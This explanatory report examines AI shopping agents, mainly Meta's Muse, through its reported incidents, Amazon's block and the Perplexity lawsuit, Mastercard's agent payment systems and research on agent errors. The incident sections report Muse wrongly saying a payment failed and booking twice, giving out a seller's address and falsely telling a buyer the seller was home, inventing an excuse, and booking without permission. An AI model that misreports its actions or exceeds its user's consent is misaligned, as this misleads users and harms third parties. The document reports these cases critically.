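A few days after the American launch, a reporter asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica and described the result in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The account below comes from a French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026). AI agents wrote and published the summary without a human reading it first, so its small details may be wrong.

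The reporter supplied card details through a process that involved the bank Chase and the payment company Stripe. The payment went through, but Muse told the reporter in an error message that the transaction had failed and the card had not been charged. When the reporter showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a Marriott confirmation number. But Muse had made two bookings for the same stay, and the hotel's staff had to cancel one so that the reporter would not be billed a second time for $408 plus taxes and fees.

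Le Fil IA does not explain why Muse booked twice. One plausible cause is a retry. A payment can succeed but the confirmation get lost, for example because a web page times out. Software that mistakes the missing confirmation for a failure may submit the order again, and the hotel then receives a second valid booking. Payment systems often guard against this by giving each order a unique reference, so that a repeated request with the same reference has no effect. That may not help when an agent fills in the hotel's online form again from the beginning, because the website treats the second attempt as a new order.

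The reporter had given Muse permission to book and pay for one stay. Le Fil IA does not mention whether Muse asked for approval again before the second booking. Such a request would have been a poor safeguard anyway, because someone who has just read that the first payment failed has good reason to approve another attempt. The best time to prevent the second booking was right after the error message, by checking the card account or calling the hotel before Muse tried again.

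The reporter apparently lost only time. The hotel's staff corrected the mistake, and the hotel gave up a booking that was genuine according to its records. If the rate had been non-refundable or the staff less helpful, the reporter might have had to pay for both rooms.

The second booking was a mistaken purchase, since Muse was allowed to book one room and booked two. The false error message is the opposite of the case American Banker's editor asked about, in which an agent reports buying a plane ticket that does not exist. The customer might struggle to reverse the charge through her bank. Mastercard allows chargebacks when a merchant charges twice for one sale, but the hotel could show two reservations with one charge for each.

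### A keyboard sale in Toronto

TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse manage his listings on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods, for one day in late September. Muse was selling for him, not buying. Robb told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that he "went into it like a guinea pig".

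The Guardian reviewed the messages and published the story on 28 September, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises its account. On a Saturday, a buyer named Usman asked whether a keyboard was still available and was immediately told it was. Muse, writing from the account of the seller, Robb, agreed on a price with Usman and sent him the address. A few hours later, Usman drove over with his wife and daughter and messaged that he was outside. The reply was "yep I'm here!", but Robb was not at home.

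Usman sent a photograph of the entrance, according to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Guardian's story. After about 20 minutes he gave up, complaining that the seller had wasted his time. An hour later Robb's account sent him an apology, apparently also written by Muse, saying the seller had been "tied up". Robb's own first message reached Usman a full day later.

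Robb and Meta disagree mainly about what he had agreed to. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* reports that he had asked Muse to handle enquiries about the keyboard, entered his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. That setting let Muse send replies without asking each time. Robb thought Muse would still ask before accepting an offer or inviting anyone to his home. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing the address.

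Meta first responded through David Singleton, an executive at its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He wrote that Meta had looked into similar reports before and had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026) pointed out at the time, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that neither this statement nor Robb's screenshots settled what had happened to Robb. After its review, Meta reported "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said the company intended to make the permission prompt clearer.

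Muse probably stayed within the permission as Meta had built it, but Robb had no good reason to think that letting it send messages also let it make appointments. Software can treat a message saying that the keyboard is available and a message giving out a home address as the same kind of action, and "Allow Always" covers both, though the difference matters a great deal to the person who lives there. Meta's promise that Muse will ask before a purchase or an email does not cover a Marketplace reply.

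Meta's finding also leaves part of the episode unexplained. A template can account for the address, but not for why Muse told a man on the pavement that the seller was there, or why it invented an excuse afterwards. Robb also says Muse accepted lowball offers without asking him. An agent can be dishonest or show poor judgement without breaching any privacy control.

Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent," according to Bot Mutiny. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model can produce a fluent confession when a user is upset with it, whether or not it has checked its records. The permission settings and the activity log are better evidence of what Muse was allowed to do.

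Robb then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but when he tested the instruction with friends, Muse shared it again, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's commentary article *Muse Said He Was Home*. If that account is correct, telling the agent to stop did not override a permission and a template already in place. A user in the same position could instead withdraw the permission and delete the address from the listing.

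Robb's clearest chance to prevent the visit came when he chose "Allow Always", before any buyer had written. After that, he could have stopped it only by watching the conversation, which would have defeated the purpose of delegating it. He says he received no notice of the deal or the meeting, and Sood reports that Robb learned of both afterwards from Muse. Usman could not have prevented the visit because he believed throughout that he was writing to Robb.

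Nobody lost money on the keyboard. Usman fared worst, making a wasted trip with his family, though he had never agreed to deal with an AI agent. Robb lost the sale that evening, and a stranger had his address. Sataua reports that the two men later made amends.

Of the four ways a purchase can go wrong, this comes closest to a mistaken purchase, except that Muse was acting for the seller. Muse had real authority to deal with buyers and used it in a way its user did not want. To Usman, it looked as though the seller had failed to deliver. If he had paid in advance, he would have had an ordinary complaint against Robb, regardless of whether Robb or Muse had written the messages.

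### Ten items on hold at The RealReal

The RealReal, an American website for second-hand luxury goods, reserves an item for 20 minutes when a shopper puts it in the cart. Most of its goods are one of a kind, so nobody else can buy that item until the hold ends. The time limit is meant to stop shoppers from reserving items indefinitely.

Mia Sato, a reporter at The Verge, used Muse to get round the limit. In an article published on 22 October, she described asking it to put the ten newest listings from a favourite brand in her cart. According to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours*, she also told it to add them again whenever the holds expired. Other shoppers could not buy the items for much of the day, except during short gaps between holds. Muse bought none of them, and Sato ended the test herself.

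EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* gives a different version, in which Sato repeated the request after each hold expired. If she had to ask every 20 minutes, Muse saved her some clicking, but if she asked only once, it did something few people would have the patience to do. Holding ten items for six hours takes 18 rounds and 180 additions to the cart, and an agent can keep that up overnight.

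In both versions of events, Muse followed its user's instructions. Sato had given it access to the cart and could have stopped it at any time. Meta's designers let Muse place holds without asking because a hold costs the user nothing and is easy to undo. They based the approval requirement on the consequences for the user, but here the consequences fell on other people.

Those people were shoppers who wanted one of the ten items and, potentially, The RealReal and the owners whose goods it was selling. Of these, only The RealReal might have been able to stop Muse, by limiting how often one account may reserve the same item. Radar Digital notes that the test does not prove that anyone gave up on a purchase or lost money.

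The case fits none of the four ways a purchase can go wrong, because it involved no purchase, thief, planted instruction or mistake. Banks and card networks have no role either, since no money moved. The RealReal's chief technology officer, Luke Friang, first told The Verge that the company would keep letting outside agents browse, log in and use its marketplace. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that within days the company was making it harder for those agents to log in, add items to the cart and check out. These restrictions also affect users whose agents behave well.

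### Complaints from inside Meta

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than two dozen internal posts from Meta employees about things Muse had done that nobody wanted. Some employees received messages about product orders they had not placed. One, who was used to getting fishing weather from Muse, received the balances of two bank accounts and said he had never discussed banking with it.

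Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". Its spokesperson said many of the messages were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to somebody else. For a shopper, an invented order is the less alarming possibility, but she still has to spend time checking her bank account and the shop's records to find out whether she has bought anything.

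The most serious purchase report is a brief line from the investigation, quoted by Waldvogel (2026), in which an employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If that is accurate, Muse spent money without its user's agreement, which the approval card should prevent. It is unclear from the quoted line whether the employee had earlier given Muse a broad permission, as Robb had. Without one, the booking would be closer to an unauthorised payment than a mistaken purchase. A non-refundable booking also leaves no easy remedy, unlike the second room in Santa Monica. Paul reports that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

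Reuters found a similar problem when it tested how Muse had come to read an employee's private Signal messages. Staff at the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, helped with the test. On an Android phone, Muse retrieved the text of the messages through a permission to see notifications, which the user had granted during setup. Like Robb, the user had formally granted a permission without foreseeing what Muse could do with it.

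### How often Muse makes mistakes

A single incident can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happens. It can also disprove a promise that a failure will never happen, but Meta makes no such promise about mistakes in general. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said at the launch that it was impossible to rule out mistakes.

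Muse's error rate can't be calculated from public information, because neither the number of mistakes nor the total number of attempts is public. The total is probably large. Even if only a quarter of the 3 million weekly users buy anything through Muse, that makes 750,000 buyers. If they made a million purchases in total, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 1,000 mistaken purchases, and a rate of one in ten would mean 100,000. The handful of news stories about mistakes could have resulted from either rate.

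News stories are also an unrepresentative sample. Reporters and reviewers try new products early and push them harder than most people do, and they are more likely to write about a stranger at the door than a correct grocery order. Many of the internal posts came from a group that Meta set up for reporting problems. Both sources therefore make Muse look worse than it is. But a customer who pays S$15 too much because Muse missed a cheaper shop may never find out, so the most common mistakes could be ones that nobody reports.

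Small tests are a poor guide to how often Muse fails. The payments publication PYMNTS tried Muse on three basic errands at launch and found that it struggled with all three, in one case because a checkout did not go through (PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*). PYMNTS blamed the setup, with its credentials and app connections, more than the AI's reasoning. Even if all three errands count as failures, an agent that fails only 37% of the time would fail three independent errands in a row about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The Straits Times' failed cancellation on Chope was also a single attempt.

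Meta knows how many purchases Muse has completed, and it could settle much of this by counting how many of them users cancelled, returned or disputed within a month. Comparing the result with purchases the same people made themselves would be more informative, because people also make mistakes, such as booking the wrong hotel.

### Experiments with shopping agents

Researchers can measure error rates by giving an agent the same task many times and changing one thing at a time. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and asked AI agents to buy a particular kind of product. They randomly varied each item's position on the page, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. Because the variation was random, a consistent change in what the agents bought had to come from the feature the researchers had changed.

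An unbiased agent shown a page with eight equally good pairs of headphones should choose each position about 12.5% of the time. The agents instead strongly favoured some positions, and different models favoured different ones. They also tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored" and to prefer those that the shop endorsed. All of them favoured lower prices and higher ratings, but by very different amounts. Two customers who give the same instruction to different agents may therefore end up with different headphones for reasons that neither would care about.

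The first version of the study tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A later version added newer models and found that agents had become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, such as choosing the cheapest of several identical items. The position biases remained, even when the agents read the shop's data as plain text instead of looking at the page. An update to a model could also change which products it favoured, so a customer's agent might suddenly choose differently even though she had changed nothing.

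*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research, simulated a market of 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. The customers' agents looked for restaurant meals or home repairs, exchanged messages with the businesses, compared offers and paid with simulated money. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and what each business charged, so they could calculate the best possible result and measure how close the agents came to it.

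The strongest models came close when the search tool returned only the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to pick them out of many results. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, so a fast reply was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

The Microsoft team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models. Newer and larger models generally got better results for their customers. When some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents, a few models resisted almost completely, but weaker ones could send their payments to the manipulator. The stronger models still tended to choose the first offer.

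Neither study tested Muse, and AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the effects may be quite different in size now. The experiments also test whether an agent chooses well, while Muse's documented failures in Santa Monica and Toronto came from losing track of a payment and from using a permission more broadly than its user expected. Choosing a better hotel would not have prevented the second booking. To measure that kind of error, researchers would have to run Muse through several hundred checkouts, interrupt some of the confirmations and count the duplicate orders.

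## Amazon's block on Muse and other sellers' terms for agents

On the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026 (Monday in Singapore), Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on Amazon.com, 12 days after Muse became available in the United States. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a message that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had earlier asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

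Amazon complained that Meta never told it that Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. It also alleged that Muse scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so customers see products that don't reflect their shopping history. Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. She argued that those businesses operate openly and accept a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part.

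Meta did not respond to requests for comment from Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire. In its launch announcement, it had already addressed one of the complaints by promising that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". The two companies' accounts could both be true, though TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes them as partly contradictory. Muse cannot read the stored password to an Amazon account, but Meta still holds it, and Amazon objects to that. The announcement does not address the complaint that Muse shops without identifying itself.

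### Whose permission counts

Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, asks how Muse differs from a human assistant. If he hired someone to buy a few things on Amazon, he argues, Amazon seemingly couldn't stop them. Perplexity, an AI search company in a similar dispute with Amazon, makes the same point in more legal language. It claims that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*.

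Amazon answers that a customer can let Muse use her account, but only Amazon can decide what software may access its website. Similarly, a physical shop can turn away a customer's assistant while still welcoming the customer.

The comparison with a human assistant also weakens as the number of users grows. A human assistant learns what one employer buys, while Meta runs agents for millions of people and could learn what all of them buy. Gruber suspects that this worries Amazon more than the philosophical question does, and that Meta would not let other companies' agents use Facebook and Instagram freely.

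### Amazon's case against Perplexity

American courts have begun to consider this dispute in a case about Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco on 4 November 2025, alleging that Comet logged in to customers' accounts and placed orders while looking like an ordinary browser, and that Perplexity continued after several demands to stop. Amazon argued that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

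Amazon based its main claim on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking. It had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had accessed a computer without authorization. Amazon also relied on a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorization and concluded that Perplexity lost its right to enter when Amazon revoked permission, according to JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's law and technology journal. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and told it to destroy the data it had obtained from them. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges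 Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the judge allowed seven days for an appeal and that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, then put the order on hold.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. It decided that Amazon was unlikely to prove the first part of the test, because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI litigation, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer is therefore the only machine that contacts Amazon. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary for retailers, quotes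 the court as calling the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

The court did not have to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the seller objects, because Amazon's claim was likely to fail on access. It limited the ruling to the facts of the case. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods" on the other legal issues. Sheridan and colleagues note that sellers can still sue for breach of their terms.

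Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Judge Milan Smith said in the August ruling that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

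In the latest known step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and Constantin writes that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The disputed statement could matter a good deal if it concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the August ruling depended partly on that connection. The case is back in the district court, and no ruling so far has settled whether Perplexity is liable for breaking Amazon's terms.

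### Why the ruling may not protect Muse

Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so its requests to Amazon come from Meta's equipment, not the customer's laptop. The Ninth Circuit gave weight to the fact that Perplexity's servers did not connect directly to Amazon's. Meta's servers do connect directly when Muse uses Amazon, so Amazon could argue that Meta, rather than the customer, is accessing its computers.

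Amazon could also cite *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a case Meta won under its old name. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit decided that Power Ventures, which gathered users' social media contacts in one place, had broken the same hacking law. The users had agreed to it, but the company carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Perplexity ruling left that precedent standing. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) is one of several legal commentaries on the Perplexity ruling.

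Meta could reasonably reply that each virtual machine serves a single user, who tells it what to do, so it resembles a computer that the customer rents. If the agent is only a tool, it may not matter much where it runs. That argument seems plausible to me, but the August ruling does not establish it.

Even if Meta won completely on this point, Muse might not regain access to Amazon's store. The appeals court decided that Perplexity was probably not hacking when people used Comet, but it did not order Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon can still try to block an agent by technical means.

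### Amazon's security and commercial reasons

A seller that cannot tell an agent from its customer may also struggle to tell the agent from a thief who has the customer's password. If Muse identified itself, Amazon could limit how fast it orders, ask for extra confirmation of expensive purchases, or trace a run of faulty orders to one software update. Meta's stored passwords are also an attractive target for thieves. If somebody stole them, Amazon would have to deal with the fraudulent orders, although it had no say in how Meta protected the passwords. Sellers also do some of the work of fixing agents' mistakes, as the hotel staff in Santa Monica did when they cancelled Muse's second booking.

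Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, around 10% of its revenue, TechSpot reports. Sellers pay for those ads because people see them while shopping, but an agent might skip them, as the agents in Allouah and colleagues' experiment tended to do. Meta also plans to take a cut of purchases, so a shop could end up paying to reach customers it already had. Bishop sees the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

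Amazon was restricting AI companies long before Muse appeared. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) describes blocks on two more of OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages for its products. One of these crawlers looks up live information when a ChatGPT user asks a question. EMARKETER reports that Amazon also blocked Project Mariner, Google's shopping agent. The blocked products had different designs, which suggests that Amazon objects to more than the way Muse stores passwords.

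Amazon's treatment of other shops makes its argument about consent harder to accept. Its Buy for Me feature uses an AI agent to buy from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon, noticed orders around Christmas 2025 from strange email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". She then discovered that Amazon had copied her product listings. She didn't mind at first, because the orders brought in customers, but then people began to complain. The Information found other retailers who objected that Amazon had not asked them and that some listings contained errors. The email addresses did show Burzio where the orders came from, whereas Amazon says Muse does not show sellers this.

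The security complaints may still be true, since a company can have both a sound reason and a profit motive for the same decision. Their weight would be easier to judge if Meta made Muse identify itself on every page. That would answer the complaint about secrecy, but in the statement Hendrickson also claims a right to refuse agents that identify themselves. Because such agents are easier to block, Meta has an incentive to keep Muse anonymous wherever it expects a refusal, which gives sellers more reason to distrust it.

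### Other sellers' terms

Delta Air Lines, the American passenger railway Amtrak and the bank JPMorgan Chase also block outside agents, according to Koh. She attributes such blocks in general to security concerns and conflicting commercial interests. Travel companies may also be careful because a mistake in the name, date or route on a ticket can be expensive to correct.

Walmart has been more welcoming to agents. It announced that customers would soon be able to create a separate profile for an agent within their accounts, which would keep the agent's purchases apart from their own. Both Walmart and the customer could then see which orders the agent had placed, which would deal with much of the identification problem without banning agents.

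Shopify lets agents help with shopping but requires a person to review the order before payment. Muse should meet this condition when it shows the customer an approval card for each purchase. Broad permission given in advance might not count as a review, because the orders would not exist yet.

The eight Singapore partners agreed to connect with Muse, though some of the connectors may not be working yet. Singapore Airlines is one of them, while another airline, Delta, keeps agents out. Shopee and Lazada also agreed, whereas Amazon, which runs a large marketplace as they do, blocks Muse. Shopee and Lazada may expect Muse to bring them customers who would otherwise shop elsewhere, while Amazon already has most American shoppers' attention and has more to lose.

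A partner knows that Muse is coming and can decide what the connector may do, but permission to use the connector does not necessarily extend to Muse's browser. If a customer sends the browser to a partner's website before the connector is ready, the website's terms may not allow it. The September reports about Amazon concern its American store, so they do not show whether Muse can use its Singapore site.

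### What happens to an order that breaks the terms

Suppose a shop's terms forbid outside agents, but Muse gets through and orders the S$100 headphones. Amazon's pop-up message suggests that the shop would hold the customer responsible. She agreed to the terms when she opened her account, while Meta may never have agreed to them. She could therefore be in breach of contract because Muse placed the order, even if it chose the right headphones.

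The most immediate risk is that the shop cancels the order. If it cancels before dispatch and refunds her S$100, she may still have missed a sale price elsewhere. With a flight, the fare may have gone up in the meantime. A shop could also suspend her account, which would affect purchases she makes without Muse.

Returning goods may also be harder. Many shops let customers return goods they don't want, and where the law does not require this, a shop can set conditions, such as refusing these returns for orders placed by unauthorised agents. That would matter most after a mistaken purchase. If goods arrive broken, the customer may have legal rights that do not depend on the shop's returns policy.

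When an agent does not identify itself, the shop also has weaker evidence in a dispute. Suppose the customer tells her bank that she never ordered the headphones. The shop can show that somebody logged in with her password and gave her usual address, but not whether that was the customer, Muse or a thief. An agent profile like Walmart's would narrow the possibilities, but it would not show what she had asked the agent to buy.

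Muse's activity log could fill in some of the missing detail, but the customer might hesitate to use it, because a log proving that Muse picked the wrong headphones would also prove that she used an agent at a shop that bans agents. The shop may have good records of its own. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to keep old versions of their pages, prices and disclosures so that they can distinguish what the site displayed from what an AI tool showed its user. To make the same comparison, the customer needs to save Muse's description of the product before she approves the purchase.

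## Mastercard Agent Pay and the "turning point" claim

On 26 October 2026, two days before Muse launched in Singapore, Fortune published an interview with Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, in which he called the current moment in agentic commerce "a bit of a turning point". *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Lambert credited mass-market personal agents such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots with bringing adoption sooner than the industry had expected. He was speaking about personal agents in general, not about Singapore.

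Roberts's article describes an unprecedented shopping spree, but Lambert was more cautious. He spoke of real adoption as still to come, saying the industry was "rapidly getting to something that will see real adoption".

### What the industry had expected

A year earlier, Lambert said, he and other industry leaders thought agentic commerce would rely on MCP and ACP. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects an AI model to tools and information. Mastercard, for example, uses it to let AI assistants read its technical documentation. ACP, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, handles the checkout between a buyer, an agent and a shop. OpenAI and Stripe maintain it, according to Chargeflow, a company that sells chargeback services. Roberts describes both as protocols for communication between agents, which isn't quite right for either. The protocol for that is Agent2Agent, which Mastercard's *Scaling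 agentic commerce with trust* (2025) lists separately from the other two.

Roberts also writes that MCP and ACP require some technical skill, which is true for developers and shops but not for shoppers, who don't need to know that either exists. The work they create for shops helps explain why Lambert changed his mind. An agent can buy through ACP only from shops that have connected to it, while an agent with a browser can try any shop with a website. OpenAI dropped its own Instant Checkout feature in March 2026, though some shops still use ACP.

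Calling the protocols obsolete would go too far. Muse itself seems to default to a structured route when a shop's systems support one, and sellers such as Amazon can block browser agents. Personal agents have attracted the shoppers, but many of their orders may still go through the protocols.

### What shoppers do and what they tell surveys

The strongest evidence for Lambert's claim is how quickly people took up Muse. But its 10 million accounts do not show how many orders it has placed, and Roberts gives no purchase figures from Mastercard. Mastercard could provide better evidence, because it should be able to count the payments agents make with its tokens.

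Other figures that payment companies cite are similarly indirect. Visa announced in October 2025 that AI-driven traffic to American retail sites had grown by 4,700% in a year, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). Growth that fast usually starts from a very small base, and the figure measures visits rather than purchases. Mastercard cites research forecasting that agentic commerce could influence 55% of Australian consumer transactions by 2030, but "influence" might include a shopper who asks an AI for advice and then pays herself.

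Surveys suggest that most people don't want to let AI pay for them yet. ACI Worldwide, a payments company, commissioned a survey of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with letting AI buy for them. The features they valued most were price-drop alerts and comparisons between shops, each chosen by 35%. Mastercard's own research found that over two thirds of consumers did not yet trust agentic AI.

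The 7% figure weakens Lambert's claim less than it seems to, because Muse normally asks before it buys. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, also asks users to approve each purchase, using a biometric check such as Face ID. So far only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use it.

Attitudes may also change with experience. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, expects people to give agents more authority as they use them and gain confidence, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, points to online shopping and mobile payments, which people also distrusted at first. Those are fair precedents, but both succeeded, and people also distrusted some payment products that never caught on.

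The evidence so far supports a turning point in what Waller called agent-assisted shopping, where the person keeps control of the purchase, but it is much weaker for agents that pay on their own. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* reported that the card networks were not projecting an immediate transformation of consumer checkout. Visa highlighted payments between businesses instead.

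### Mastercard's interest in the claim

In May 2025, soon after Mastercard launched Agent Pay, Lambert was already saying that consumers were increasingly turning to AI agents to buy things online (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), so his enthusiasm in October 2026 is weak evidence that anything had changed. His admission that he had backed the wrong technology is more informative, since Mastercard gains little from it.

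Mastercard has much to gain if people believe the rest of the "turning point" claim. An agent can choose how to pay, and it might bypass cards. Axios' *Mastercard moves to set the rules for AI commerce* (2026) reports that the company is positioning itself to provide the underlying infrastructure for AI shopping. American Banker's *Mastercard, Visa embrace agentic AI* reports that Mastercard has also been looking for revenue beyond payment acceptance because competition and regulation have put pressure on its transaction fees. Phil Bruno, ACI Worldwide's chief strategy officer, told Sataua that the card companies were in "a land grab for infrastructure standards" that could keep commerce in their systems for decades. A shop or bank that thinks the turning point has arrived is more likely to adopt Mastercard's standard now.

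### How Agent Pay identifies an agent

Agent Pay is Mastercard's system for card payments that AI agents make for consumers. Mastercard (2025) announced it on 29 April 2025 as an extension of the tokens already used for contactless phone payments and for cards that shops keep on file. Roberts' article also discusses x402 and payments of a few cents, which are part of a separate product, Agent Pay for Machines.

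Before an agent can pay, its operator must register it and Mastercard must verify it, according to Mastercard's launch statement. Each agent gets its own identity on the network, so banks and shops can see who is behind a purchase, although an identified agent can still choose the wrong product.

Mastercard then replaces the customer's card number with an Agentic Token. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes first live agentic transaction in Singapore with DBS and UOB* reports that Mastercard issues a different token to each agent. The network can trace the token back to both the customer's card and the agent, according to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, a vendor's guide rather than a Mastercard document. A customer with two shopping agents should be able to cancel one agent's token without affecting the other or replacing her card.

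On 17 September 2026, Mastercard introduced an option that lets people give an agent a virtual card and allow it to buy without asking each time. Sataua reports that the cardholder can cap spending, restrict the agent to certain shops or require approval before checkout. The option appears to be the product that Mastercard built with Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, and that PYMNTS describes in *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026).

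When the agent visits a shop, it adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests under a standard called Web Bot Auth. Many shops deliver their pages through a company such as Cloudflare, which can check the signature, let approved agents in and keep unknown bots out. The agent then fills in the shop's normal checkout form with a version of the token that fits the usual card fields. Mastercard designed this route so that small shops wouldn't have to write new code. Shops that connect more closely can also receive the customer's spending limit, the contents of the basket and how long her permission lasts.

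The issuer receives a payment request much like any other, except that the token shows an agent is involved. Eco describes an extra check on whether the payment falls within what the customer authorised when she set up the agent. This could reduce false declines. In Muse's browser mode, by contrast, the shop and the issuer might both be unaware that software placed the order.

### How Verifiable Intent records the customer's permission

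A token can show which agent paid, but a bank or shop may also need to know what the customer asked for. Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent for this purpose on 5 March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. By September, Mastercard was saying that Agent Pay used it.

The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), builds the record from up to three signed layers:

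1. A credential provider, presumably the customer's bank in many cases, vouches for her identity and her card. This layer lasts about a year and contains the key that her phone or other device will use to sign.
2. The customer signs her instruction with that key. If she is present, she approves the exact basket and price, and her approval lasts about 15 minutes. If she wants the agent to buy later, she signs a set of limits and names the agent that may act on them. That permission can last from 24 hours to 30 days.
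3. An agent acting later signs the final purchase, in two parts that last about five minutes. The payment details go to the network and the basket goes to the shop. A matching code in both parts shows that they belong to the same order.

Splitting the purchase in two protects the customer's privacy, because the network can check the amount without seeing everything she bought. Banks and shops can reveal more to each other if they need to investigate fraud or a dispute.

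Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the shop, while the product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context. This division is sensible because a computer can easily check whether S$99 is less than S$100, but not whether headphones are "comfortable". It also means that the system has stricter checks on spending than on whether the customer gets what she wanted.

### Two concert tickets for S$300

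Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives the example of an assistant that watches ticket prices and buys seats within a set budget, the kind of purchase Agent Pay is designed to handle. Suppose a customer wants two tickets to a concert in Singapore. She tells her agent to spend no more than S$300, including fees, to buy only from one named ticket site, and to keep trying for 14 days. She checks these limits on her phone and signs them.

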